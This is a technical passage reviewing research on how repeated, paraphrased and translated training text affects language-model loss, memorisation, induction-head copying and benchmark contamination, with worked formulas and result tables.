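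The learning-rate schedule also affects how many times a domain can be repeated before loss on it rises. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Li and colleagues found that loss rose after fewer repeats when this decay started earlier, and that a constant learning rate allowed the most repeats. They suggest that a model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low.

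Li and colleagues tested whether repetition in one domain harms predictions elsewhere by fixing the share of mathematics and replacing distinct mathematical text with repeats. Going from one to four repeats changed loss on scientific papers and news very little. When they did the same with Wikipedia, loss on new Wikipedia text rose sharply beyond two repeats. At these moderate counts, the harm seems to stay mostly within the repeated domain. The experiment does not show whether this holds at 100 repeats.

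Measuring loss on a scarce domain also requires a clean held-out set, since a small collection can contain near-duplicates. Wang and Kanamori scored their models on clean text and on text that overlapped heavily with the repeated training documents. For a 50-million-parameter model, loss was 0.129 nats lower on the overlapping text than on the clean text after one pass, and 0.579 nats lower after 48. The gap was only 0.074 nats for a model that had never trained on the domain, so most of the gap at 48 repeats came from training on similar text. Loss on the clean text also fell during the first few repeats, which confirms that moderate repetition brought a real improvement.

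### What a percentage of duplicates leaves out

The share of a corpus that deduplication removes can be a poor guide to how much the duplicates harm a model. Suppose deduplication shrinks one corpus by 67% and another by 10%. If every document in the first had three copies, training on the original would amount to three epochs over the same text. At 20 tokens per parameter, Chai and Xiong's formula for whole corpora gives an excess loss of about 0.006 bpb, or 0.016 nats. If the 10% removed from the second came from a small pool of documents with 155 copies each, a model with 344 million parameters could have an excess loss of about 0.08 nats and waste a third of its compute.

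When two corpora have similar repeat counts, the one with the lower percentage of repeated text can still produce the worse model. In the test of concentrated repeats, the run that drew a third of its tokens from repeated text did worse than the run that drew half.

A more informative report would give the number of training tokens in each range of repeat counts, such as 2 to 4, 5 to 20, 21 to 100 and more than 100. The repeat counts need to be for the training run rather than the corpus, because a run may use only a sample of the corpus, give some documents extra weight or make several passes.

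Interpreting such a table still requires knowing the model's size and training budget. For example, repeating a tenth of the text 150 times is close to the worst case for a 344-million-parameter model, but the worst repeat count for a 34-million-parameter model is much higher. The kind of text also matters, as does whether fresh text of the same kind is available to replace the copies.

Developers cannot yet calculate the total harm from repetition in a real corpus. Hernandez et al. and Chudnovsky et al. gave every repeated document in a run the same repeat count. Real corpora contain many counts at once, from articles with two copies to notices with tens of thousands, and these experiments do not show whether the harms from different counts add up.

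## Why concentrated repetition harms generalisation

Concentrated repetition does more harm than leaving out the repeated text would, so it must also make the model worse at predicting other text. Wang and Kanamori measured a rise in loss at high repeat counts. They calculated that the diminishing value of repeats in Sedova and colleagues' formula could not produce this rise by itself, so they added a separate term for harm.

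Researchers have proposed two main explanations for the harm. Memorising the repeated text may use up part of the model's capacity, and the copies may give too much weight to accidental details of a few texts.

### Memorisation and capacity

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that training can favour memorisation even when memorising makes the model worse at predicting all other text. In their rounded figures, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 nats and a model half that size has a loss of 2.2. Suppose 10% of the training tokens come from a repeated pool, and memorised text has a loss of zero. If the larger model memorises the pool but predicts everything else as badly as the smaller one, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98 nats. If it memorises nothing, its loss is 2.0. Training minimises this average, so it favours the model that memorises, which is worse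 on new text.

With f = 3%, the same trade would give an average loss of 0.97 × 2.2 = 2.13 nats, which is worse than 2.0. At this fraction, memorisation lowers the average only if it raises the loss on other text by less than about 0.06 nats. This fits the much smaller damage that Hernandez and colleagues measured at 3%.

The harm from memorising repeated text depends on the size of the repeated pool. A model cannot memorise a large pool that it sees only twice, and a tiny pool takes up hardly any of its capacity. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the harm peaks in between, where the pool is small enough to memorise but large enough to use much of the model's capacity.

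The peak occurs where training loss on the repeated text is near zero, which fits this explanation. Simple linear models behave similarly. *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020) reports simulations in which test error is highest where training error reaches zero. In ordinary linear regression, this happens when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.

The coincidence is only a correlation. More repeats make a pool easier to memorise, but they also increase the influence of each repeated document, and either effect could raise the test loss. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's capacity the memorised text occupied.

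### How much room memorised text takes

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. They calculated the amount memorised as the total information in the data, in bits, minus the bits still needed to encode the data using the trained model. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

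They then trained models on web text. Test loss got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and improved quickly once the information exceeded it. This supports a link between capacity and a peak in test loss, but these runs repeated the whole training set, not a small pool within fresh text.

By this measure, the most harmful pool in the 2022 experiment would take up about a tenth of the model's capacity. Storing its 100 million tokens at 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token takes about 290 million bits, and a model with 800 million parameters can hold about 2.9 billion. Losing a tenth of its capacity should not make a model perform like a model half its size. For the 344-million-parameter model of Chudnovsky and colleagues, the worst pool of 4.5 million tokens comes to about 19 million bits, or 1.5% of capacity.

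These percentages may be too low. A model that spends 90% of its training on fresh text probably stores repeated text less efficiently than one trained only on repeated text. Estimates of capacity also vary, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for very small transformers. At that rate, the two pools would fill 46% and 7% of their models. If storage is inefficient, the capacity explanation is therefore plausible for the 2022 experiment, but it is still hard to reconcile with the 2026 one.

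Other experiments suggest that different material can compete for capacity in a small model. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), models learned facts about 15,000 fictional people. A model trained only on biographies had 83.8% accuracy on them, but one also trained on the same facts as questions and answers had 18.8%. Accuracy on the questions was nearly 100%. When the two formats used separate sets of tokens, accuracy on biographies was 51.5%, so the competition depended on how the text was encoded as well as how much there was.

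The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 6 million parameters could not reach a low loss on both its original training text and new text. Larger models forgot less, but penalising changes to predictions on the original text reduced forgetting much more than adding parameters did.

### Copying and induction heads

Hernandez and colleagues also looked for abilities that repetition harms more than general prediction. They chose copying from earlier in the same passage because a model that can do this can do it with any text, including text it has never seen.

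Transformers contain attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to draw on at each position. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a passage contains the name "Potter", which the tokenizer splits into "Pot" and "ter", and the model has just reached a second "Pot":

1. A head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at each position, which token came before. The first "ter" therefore carries the information that it follows "Pot".
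2. The induction head searches for a token that follows "Pot" and finds this "ter".
3. It raises the probability that "ter" comes next.

Researchers detect induction heads with a prefix-matching score. To compute it, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, then average these shares. Because the sequence is random, the model cannot rely on memorised text.

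To test copying itself, Hernandez and colleagues measured loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied 11 times. They compared each result with those of models trained on fresh text to find the equivalent model size. With f = 3%, the worst repeat count had these effects:

| Measure | Reduction in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Loss on new text | At most 1.15 times |
| Prefix-matching score | 1.47 times, on average |
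| Copying the *Harry Potter* paragraph | Up to 3 times |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for prefix matching: a factor of 1.47 in one place, an equivalent reduction of 32% in another and a factor of 2 in a third. The table uses 1.47 because two of the three figures are equivalent to it.

Repetition harmed copying more than general loss at every repeated fraction, but it harmed prefix matching more than general loss only at the lower fractions. Copying failed completely in the most affected models, which had two layers and were trained with f = 50% at the worst repeat count. An unaffected model's loss on the paragraph falls with each further copy, but theirs did not fall at all. The result was about the same with a 125-character excerpt, so the paragraph's length did not cause the failure.

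Individual predictions also show the damage. In the last three occurrences of "Potters", a one-layer model trained on fresh text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while one trained with f = 10% gave it less than 4%. One-layer models are too shallow to form induction heads, so they copy by a simpler method. Repetition therefore also harms copying that doesn't rely on induction heads.

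Results for two-layer models were more mixed. The model trained on fresh text assigned a probability of 68% to the "ley" in "unDursleyish", and the one trained with repetition assigned 0.4%, but the second model did slightly better on some other names. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence of either.

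Tests on Python code, which differs from the models' training text, showed almost the opposite pattern. The additional damage appeared mainly at f = 50% and 90%, where Hernandez and colleagues report average model-size multipliers of 0.84 and 0.75. These multipliers are presumably relative to the damage on ordinary text, which was already much larger at those fractions.

The paper's fine-tuning experiment is evidence that lost storage capacity doesn't fully explain the harm. If the memorised text had only taken up capacity, forgetting it during training on Python should have freed that capacity, yet the models still performed like ones 1.6 times smaller. The paper gives this figure for f = 90% in two places and for f = 50% in another.

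### The role of induction heads

Damage to induction heads would explain the loss of copying only if ordinary models depend on these heads to copy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that switching off the strongest induction head made small open models worse at completing copied sequences, but switching off the feedforward block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, did at least as much harm. In a 70-million-parameter model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the block.

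A model can also copy well with few induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. At 1.7 billion parameters, they copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, although they had only 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The direct test on the *Harry Potter* paragraph is therefore stronger evidence of poor copying than a low count of induction heads.

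Some kinds of repetition help induction heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to look up the value paired with a given token earlier in a sequence. The models learned this up to four times faster when the token recurred within the sequence, and up to twice as fast when a few tokens were looked up unusually often across training. With too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, which failed on test sequences without repetition. Aoyama and colleagues likewise found stronger induction heads when more of the training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens.

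These findings may be compatible with the damage Hernandez and colleagues measured. Copying from earlier in a passage helps a model predict a name that recurs there. But if the whole document recurs across training, the model can predict the name from memory, so it gains less from learning to copy. In one two-layer model, Hernandez and colleagues thought a head using the simpler copying method had replaced the induction head entirely.

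### Shared parts of the network

Very simple networks can store individual examples instead of general patterns. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on datasets of different sizes. The networks represented single data points when data was scarce and shifted to features that many points shared as the datasets grew, with double descent appearing at the transition. According to a LessWrong discussion, *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Adam Jermyn extended the work to repeated data and found that one network can contain both kinds of representation.

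In language models, memorised text and general knowledge may rely on the same neurons. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models on 20,000 short stories seen once and 100 stories seen 128 times. Loss on the repeated stories and on new ones fell together. When the researchers switched off the neurons that seemed most responsible for the memorised stories, predictions on new stories got worse. This harm was smaller when the memorised material was random tokens.

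They then set aside 30% of the feedforward neurons for memorisation. Each document activated its own fixed selection of these neurons during training, and they switched all of these neurons off afterwards. In larger tests, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, this closed more than half of the gap between loss on repeated and new text, while validation loss stayed about the same as with normal training. Reserving neurons therefore did little harm, although it harmed smaller models more, as the capacity explanation would predict. But Ghosal and colleagues chose settings in which repetition improved validation loss, so they did not test the harmful middle range.

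*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives another example of shared components. In models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems, the components used for correct reasoning appeared to be a subset of those used for memorisation, but memorising the errors did not substantially harm performance on test problems.

### A linear regression with the same peak

The second explanation, excess weight, applies even without attention heads or a neural network. For example, copies in a sample make an estimated average less precise, just as they do in a validation set.

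Suppose a researcher averages 1,000 observations, each with a variance of 1. If all are independent, the average has a variance of 1,000/1,000² = 0.001. Now suppose 100 of the observations are copies in groups of r. These contain only 100/r distinct values, and each counts r times. Multiplying a value by r multiplies its variance by r², so the copies contribute (100/r) × r² = 100r, and the variance of the average is

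(900 + 100r) / 10^6

This is 0.0019 for r = 10 and 0.0109 for r = 100. When r = 100, the average is only as precise as one based on 92 independent observations, and the researcher would get a much more precise average by discarding the copies and using the other 900.

When estimating an average, the harm only rises with r, because the estimate is a single number and any error in a repeated value shifts it. The harm can fall again only if the model has enough adjustable parameters to fit the repeated examples without changing much else.

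Chudnovsky and colleagues analyse such a model. Each example has many features, which are independent random numbers, and an outcome that is an exact weighted sum of them. The learner observes only the first m features. It fits a linear regression by least squares to n unique examples and d others that each appear r times. The test error follows in five steps:

1. The unobserved features affect the outcome, but the learner cannot account for them. Their effect acts as noise with variance σ².
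2. For each example, multiply every pair of observed features. C_u is the matrix of these products summed over the unique examples, and C_d is the same for the d repeated examples, counting each once. With all the copies included, the fit depends on C_u + rC_d, so a repeated example has weight r.
3. All r copies have the same unobserved features and therefore share one noise value. Their noise adds up instead of partly cancelling, so its variance is r² times that of a single example. The noise therefore depends on C_u + r²C_d.
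4. Multiplying this noise matrix on both sides by the inverse of the fit matrix gives the variance of the errors in the fitted coefficients, in units of σ².
5. Summing these variances over the observed features, and adding the noise in the test example itself, gives the expected test error.

Test error = σ² × [1 + tr((C_u + rC_d)^(−1) (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)^(−1))]

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The 1 comes from the test example's unobserved features, which no fit can predict. The trace is the error the fit adds. With a single feature that always equals 1, it reduces to the formula for the average above.

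For example, take 100 observed features and 10,000 training rows, with 1,000 of the rows reserved for repeated examples. Averaged over random data, the trace is approximately:

| Distinct examples in the repeated group | r | Error added by the fit, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

The added error is lower in the last row because a single example can distort the fit in only one of 100 independent directions. Once the fit passes almost exactly through that example, further copies barely change the fit.

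Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the formula matched direct simulations to within numerical precision. For a given m and r, the harm was greatest for a repeated group of intermediate size, and that size grew with m, just as the most harmful pool grows with the size of a language model. They also calculated how many unique examples would give the same test error as a training set in which the repeated group filled 10%. This number fell sharply at intermediate r and partly recovered at very high r. They did not prove that the formula always produces a peak in harm, so they rely on simulations for that result.

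When every example repeats equally often, C_u is zero and r cancels out, so under the formula, repeating a whole dataset does no harm. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses linear regression trained in gradual steps and finds that extra passes over a whole dataset are at first almost as good as fresh data, but the benefit then levels off. Neither analysis accounts for the rise in loss when language models train on a whole corpus for too many epochs.

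### Comparing the explanations

The regression has no attention heads or layers, so a peak at intermediate repeat counts does not require them. Damage to induction heads may therefore result from concentrated repetition rather than be the original cause of the peak. In a transformer, this damage could still add to the harm, because a model that copies badly also predicts repeated names and phrases badly.

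The regression also helps explain how a pool can do serious harm without using up the model's capacity. In the table, the worst group has only 10 examples, while the learner has 100 coefficients. This is consistent with the low estimates of how much capacity memorised text takes up. The regression explanation is compatible with the capacity explanation of Hernandez and colleagues, since the number of coefficients limits how well the regression can fit the repeated examples separately, much as capacity does in their account.

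The least-squares regression fits all examples at once, while a language model learns gradually and can forget a document between copies. Ghosal and colleagues tracked one text that recurred every 40 training steps and found that the model repeatedly learned and partly forgot it. A hundred copies spread across training may therefore have less influence than a weight of 100 in a regression. The shared-noise argument could also apply in part to paraphrases, if they change the model's parameters in similar ways.

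Regularisation might weaken the effect. Hernandez and colleagues did not test dropout or vary weight decay, and Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, a tenth of the usual strength. Stronger weight decay greatly reduced the harm from repeating whole corpora, but these experiments do not show whether it does the same when only a small pool is repeated.

As a more direct test, Hernandez and colleagues suggested measuring how many parameters store memorised text and how this number changes across the peak. Researchers could then check whether induction heads weaken as memorised text takes up more of the model. The evidence for a peak comes from models with at most about 1 billion parameters, so the cause of any similar damage in much larger models is uncertain.

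## Paraphrases and translations that act as duplicates

Copies of a text get too much weight in training because each one pushes the model's parameters in the same direction. A paraphrase or translation could have a similar effect if the model responds to its meaning more than its wording. Kazdan and colleagues concluded in 2026 that these semantic duplicates become more harmful as models grow. But other researchers have trained better models by rewording training text than by repeating it verbatim.

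### How similar the training signals are

The gradient for a text is a list with one number for each parameter in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on that text would change if the parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to lower the loss, so two texts with similar gradients change the model in similar ways. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, as they do for exact copies, and 0 if they are at right angles.

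Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 texts from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and cut each to at most 2,000 tokens. They machine-translated every text into Chinese, French and German. They also made versions with 5% of the characters replaced, 5% of the words deleted or every other letter capitalised. They then calculated each text's gradient over all the model's parameters and compared it with the gradients of its altered versions and of unrelated English texts.

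In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were sometimes no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts, because language and capitalisation largely determined the gradient. In more capable models, versions of the same text consistently had more similar gradients than unrelated texts did. This difference developed during training, and it took fewer steps to develop in larger models.

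The results show that semantic duplicates become easier to distinguish from unrelated text, but not that they act like exact copies. For example, if unrelated pairs had a similarity of 0.05 and translations 0.30, the two groups would be easy to separate, but translations would still be far below the 1.0 of an exact copy.

### Close neighbours in large corpora

Larger models usually train on more text, which may contain more semantic duplicates. To measure this, Kazdan and colleagues calculated embeddings for about 190 million FineWeb-Edu documents. They drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour, the one with the most similar embedding. They measured the gap between the two as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

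Even without duplicates, neighbours get closer as a sample grows. If embeddings were spread evenly in d dimensions, the average gap between nearest neighbours would be proportional to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents. With d = 20, a sample ten times as large would have a gap about 21% smaller. The measured gap followed a power law in samples of up to about a million documents, but shrank much faster in samples of more than 10 million.

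Part of this acceleration may come from the sampling, since a small sample is unlikely to include both documents in a given duplicate pair. If a document has exactly one close match among the 190 million, a random sample of 1 million documents has a 0.5% chance of including that match, while a sample of 100 million has a 53% chance.

The researchers repeated the measurement on a synthetic corpus of 44 million documents, which a language model had produced by rewriting web pages. The gap stopped following its power law at a sample size about ten times smaller than before, and they concluded that the synthetic text was less varied in meaning. The synthetic corpus is also less than a quarter the size of the earlier one, so sampling could explain some of the difference.

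Two pages about the same narrow topic can have similar embeddings but contain different facts, so a close neighbour in embedding space is not always a semantic duplicate.

### Training on a limited pool

To estimate the effect on loss, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. They sampled documents with replacement, so the same document could come up again. For comparison, they trained models on text with almost no repeats.

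Small models performed almost normally even with a small pool, but the penalty grew quickly with model size. A developer who fitted a scaling law to small trial runs on such a pool would therefore underestimate the loss of the large run.

Much of this follows from how often each document recurs. At 20 training tokens per parameter and an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, the smallest model trains on 680,000 documents and the largest on 6.9 million. With a pool of 100,000 documents, the smallest model trains on each one about 7 times on average and the largest about 69 times.

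The researchers summarised the penalty as

fractional increase in loss = a × C^β × K^(−γ)

where C is training compute, K is the number of documents in the pool, and a, β and γ are fitted constants. Since γ was close to 1, doubling the pool roughly halved the penalty. The formula predicted the measured losses with an average error of 0.77%.

Kazdan and colleagues used only exact repeats in these experiments, so they inferred the harm from paraphrases and translations rather than measuring it. They chose exact repeats as a worst-case substitute because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates reliably.

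K is unknown in a real corpus, so Kazdan and colleagues propose estimating it from the average similarity between nearest neighbours in a sample. Suppose the average would be 0.80 without duplicates, duplicates have a similarity of 1, and the measured average in a sample of 1 million documents is 0.82. Then about 10% of the documents have a duplicate in the sample, since (0.82 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.1. The estimate of K is 1,000,000/(−ln 0.9), or about 9.5 million.

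Estimating K this way gave an average error of 0.90% in predicted loss, almost as low as with the true value. Paraphrases would make the estimate less certain, because their typical similarity has to be estimated from known examples. If that similarity were 0.90 instead of 1, the same measurements would give a K of only 4.5 million.

### Effective sample size

Kazdan and colleagues also derived a formula for how much semantic duplicates reduce the amount of independent training text. Suppose a model trains on n texts drawn at random from K equally common meanings. Let ρ be the similarity between the training signals of two differently worded texts with the same meaning, after subtracting the average gradient over all texts. The effective sample size follows in four steps:

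1. If all n gradients were independent and each had variance σ², their average would have variance σ²/n.
2. Any other text has a 1/K chance of sharing a given text's meaning, so each text has (n − 1)/K semantic duplicates on average.
3. Each duplicate adds a covariance of ρσ², which raises the variance of the average to (σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K].
4. An average of n_eff independent gradients has the same variance if

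n_eff = n/(1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

The table applies this formula to K = 100 million meanings.

| ρ | Effective texts, n = 100 million | Effective texts, n = 1 billion | Upper limit, K/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 1 billion | None |
| 0.2 | 83 million | 333 million | 500 million |
| 0.8 | 56 million | 111 million | 125 million |
| 1 | 50 million | 91 million | 100 million |

The same 100 million texts therefore count as about 83 million independent texts for a model with ρ = 0.2, but only 56 million for a more capable one with ρ = 0.8. The effect on loss may still be small. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, limited training data adds about 0.16 nats to Chinchilla's loss. If its effective tokens fell by the same proportions, the loss would rise by about 0.008 nats in the first case and 0.029 in the second, which would raise perplexity by roughly 1% and 3%.

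The formula is less reliable when some meanings are far more common than others. In that case, Kazdan and colleagues replace K with 1/Σw², where w is the share of texts with each meaning. If one notice made up 1% of the corpus, the replacement value could not exceed 10,000. With ρ = 0.8, 100 million texts would then count as at most about 12,500 texts, even though deleting the notice would leave 99 million other texts.

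The training runs also provide no evidence that ρ rises with model size, because they used exact copies, which have identical gradients in a model of any size, so ρ should have been 1 throughout. Kazdan and colleagues took as support for a rising ρ the fact that a formula based only on compute and pool size underpredicted the loss of the largest model on the smallest pool. A more likely cause is that repetition does more harm when a model has more parameters per unique token, as was found when whole corpora were repeated.

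### Rewording compared with verbatim repetition

Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a language model paraphrase web pages in styles such as "like Wikipedia" or as questions and answers, then trained new models on the original and paraphrased text together. They attributed the new models' improvement to the paraphrases being better written than typical web text and more varied in style, with styles that resembled those of the evaluation tasks. Neither benefit has much to do with whether a paraphrase acts as a duplicate.

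*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, compares three ways of continuing to train an early version of the model on Wikipedia text. The comparison separates the effect of better writing from the effect of variety. The team measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
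| One rewording | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewordings | 1 | 28.94% |

Training on ten rewordings scored 5.2 percentage points higher than training on the original ten times. Switching to a single reworded version accounted for 3.6 of those points, and using ten versions instead of one added the other 1.6. The report gives no measure of chance variation, so the smaller difference is uncertain. For the final training data, the developers reworded each collection at most twice.

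Some of the benefit attributed to rewording comes from adding different documents. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite and improve web pages, including many that a quality filter would have discarded. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.420 after four passes over the best original pages, 0.425 when they doubled the supply of original pages, and 0.445 when they instead added an equal amount of rewritten text.

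About 82% of the added text came from pages outside the high-quality set, so most of it was not a reworded copy of text the model had already seen. When used alone, rewritten text did worse than original text, scoring 0.270 against 0.289 with a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.317 against 0.362 with a 3-billion-parameter model. *RePro* (2025), which describes a smaller rewriting model trained to preserve meaning, also reports that 77.2% of the gain remained when the high-quality pages were left out of the rewriting.

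The most direct comparison is by Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They gave each model a tenth of the text it would normally need and either repeated that text or added new versions of it. A 1-billion-parameter model produced the new versions, some as paraphrases and others in formats such as questions and answers. They trained this generator to write well, stay faithful to the source and favour material the main model had not yet learned. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they updated the generator and produced more text.

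| Parameters | Original text available | Accuracy, verbatim repetition | Accuracy, with new versions | Accuracy, fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy is an average over nine benchmarks. A model trained on fresh text would have needed 3.4 to 5.2 times as much of it to match the models trained with new versions as to match those trained by repetition. The models trained with new versions also trained for longer, because every run continued until it stopped improving. The smallest model trained on 10.9 billion tokens with repetition and 48.0 billion with new versions. More repetition would not have closed the gap, because performance declined after its peak.

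Two of the three models did better with new versions than with an equal amount of fresh text, but this does not show that they predicted text better in general. On HellaSwag, which tests text continuation, fresh text gave the best score at every size. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 45.9% with repetition, 49.2% with new versions and 52.6% with fresh text. The largest gains over fresh text included the one on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, so practice with question formats may explain part of the advantage.

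The quality of the rewording also mattered. The smallest model recovered 79% of the accuracy gap between repetition and fresh text with the full method, but only 39% with an untrained generator. An automatic judge rated 96.1% of the trained generator's reformatted texts as faithful to their sources, compared with 34.8% of the untrained generator's. Removing the reward for faithfulness also cut the recovery to 39%, which suggests that the improvement did not come mainly from facts outside the source.

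Chen and colleagues found that their token alterations also kept repeated text useful for more training passes, so varying a text's form can help even when it adds no knowledge and doesn't improve the writing.

### Why rewording can both help and be redundant

The two sets of findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. A paraphrase can teach a model more than another copy of the same text but less than a text with new content. The reasoning behind the effective sample size leads to the same ranking. If each of K texts appears in exactly r versions, the effective number of texts is

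rK/(1 + ρ(r − 1))

With ten versions, this is K if they are exact copies (ρ = 1), 1.2K if ρ = 0.8, 3.6K if ρ = 0.2 and 10K if the texts are unrelated. Rewording is therefore better than repeating text verbatim but worse than adding new material. The HellaSwag scores are also consistent with this ranking.

The formula also predicts that rewording should lose some of its advantage as models become more capable and ρ rises. The evidence is mixed. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, the advantage, measured in equivalent fresh text, fell from 5.2 times at 400 million parameters to 3.7 times at 1.1 billion and 3.4 times at 2 billion, but the gain in accuracy rose from 3.5 to 4.1 points and then stayed there. These models are far smaller than current frontier models.

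A fixed set of paraphrases, like the original corpus, becomes less useful with repetition. Yu and Xiong found that as training continued, a falling share of both the original texts and the first set of paraphrases still helped the model. Newly generated paraphrases, chosen for what the model had not yet learned, helped more often.

The same distinction applies to Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic corpus, the one whose documents had unusually close neighbours. It improved models when mixed with original pages but did worse alone, as one would expect of text that is useful but less varied.

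### Semantic duplicates of benchmark questions

Training data can also contain semantic duplicates of evaluation data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for them in the published training data for Olmo 3. They calculated embeddings for all the fine-tuning data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each benchmark question, they selected up to 100 candidates per dataset from the 0.1% of training items with the most similar embeddings. One language model judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked the positive results.

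A search of a small part of the pretraining data found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The search missed some duplicates because of this limited coverage and because the first judge overlooked up to 30% of some types. That judge also accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce five or six false matches, so the share of problems with at least one duplicate depends heavily on how well the second check removes them.

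To measure the effect on scores, the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions, paired with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related control benchmark. For MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries, the control was a set of detective stories. For MBPP, a benchmark of Python problems, the control was HumanEval, which also contains Python problems.

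| Benchmark and training | Questions with duplicates in training | Other questions | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

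Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR by up to 22 points, even on questions whose own duplicates were not in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the model improved across the benchmark but not on the control. However, the control is weak evidence because the model scored barely above random guessing (about 24%) both before and after training.

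The coding results suggest a broader improvement. Exact duplicates of MBPP problems mainly helped with those problems, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves of MBPP and raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one way of generating them lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Training on non-duplicates with similar embeddings did not improve scores on any of the three benchmarks, so topic similarity does not explain the gains.

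The researchers also tested a more realistic amount of duplication. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given question. They applied this rate to half of MuSR by putting 500 semantic duplicates into a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten epochs, three models fine-tuned on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models fine-tuned on clean data. For Olmo 3, this was partly because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth epochs.

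### What word-matching checks miss

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' decontamination methods to the semantic duplicates they found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively. Held-out text that passes a word-matching check may therefore still have many semantic duplicates in the training data.

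Paraphrases probably bias perplexity less than exact copies do. A paraphrase can help a model predict names and facts, but not the exact wording of the held-out text. Suppose 20% of the validation tokens come from texts with paraphrases in the training data, and the paraphrases lower the loss on those tokens by 0.05 nats. The measured loss would fall by 0.01 nats and perplexity by about 1%, which could matter when comparing close variants of a model. The size of the effect is unknown because the benchmark experiments measured accuracy rather than loss.

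As with exact copies, whether such overlap is a problem depends on what the score is for. Ordinary text often restates familiar facts, so a validation set with some paraphrases can give a fair estimate of performance on it. The same set can give a misleading estimate of how well a model handles unfamiliar content.

Developers who want to measure performance on unfamiliar content can use embeddings to find possible duplicates, then check whether the meanings match. The second step is needed because only about 40% of the MBPP candidates were duplicates, even though they came from the most similar 0.1% of training items. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a small, openly available model for this check. They also recommend reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.
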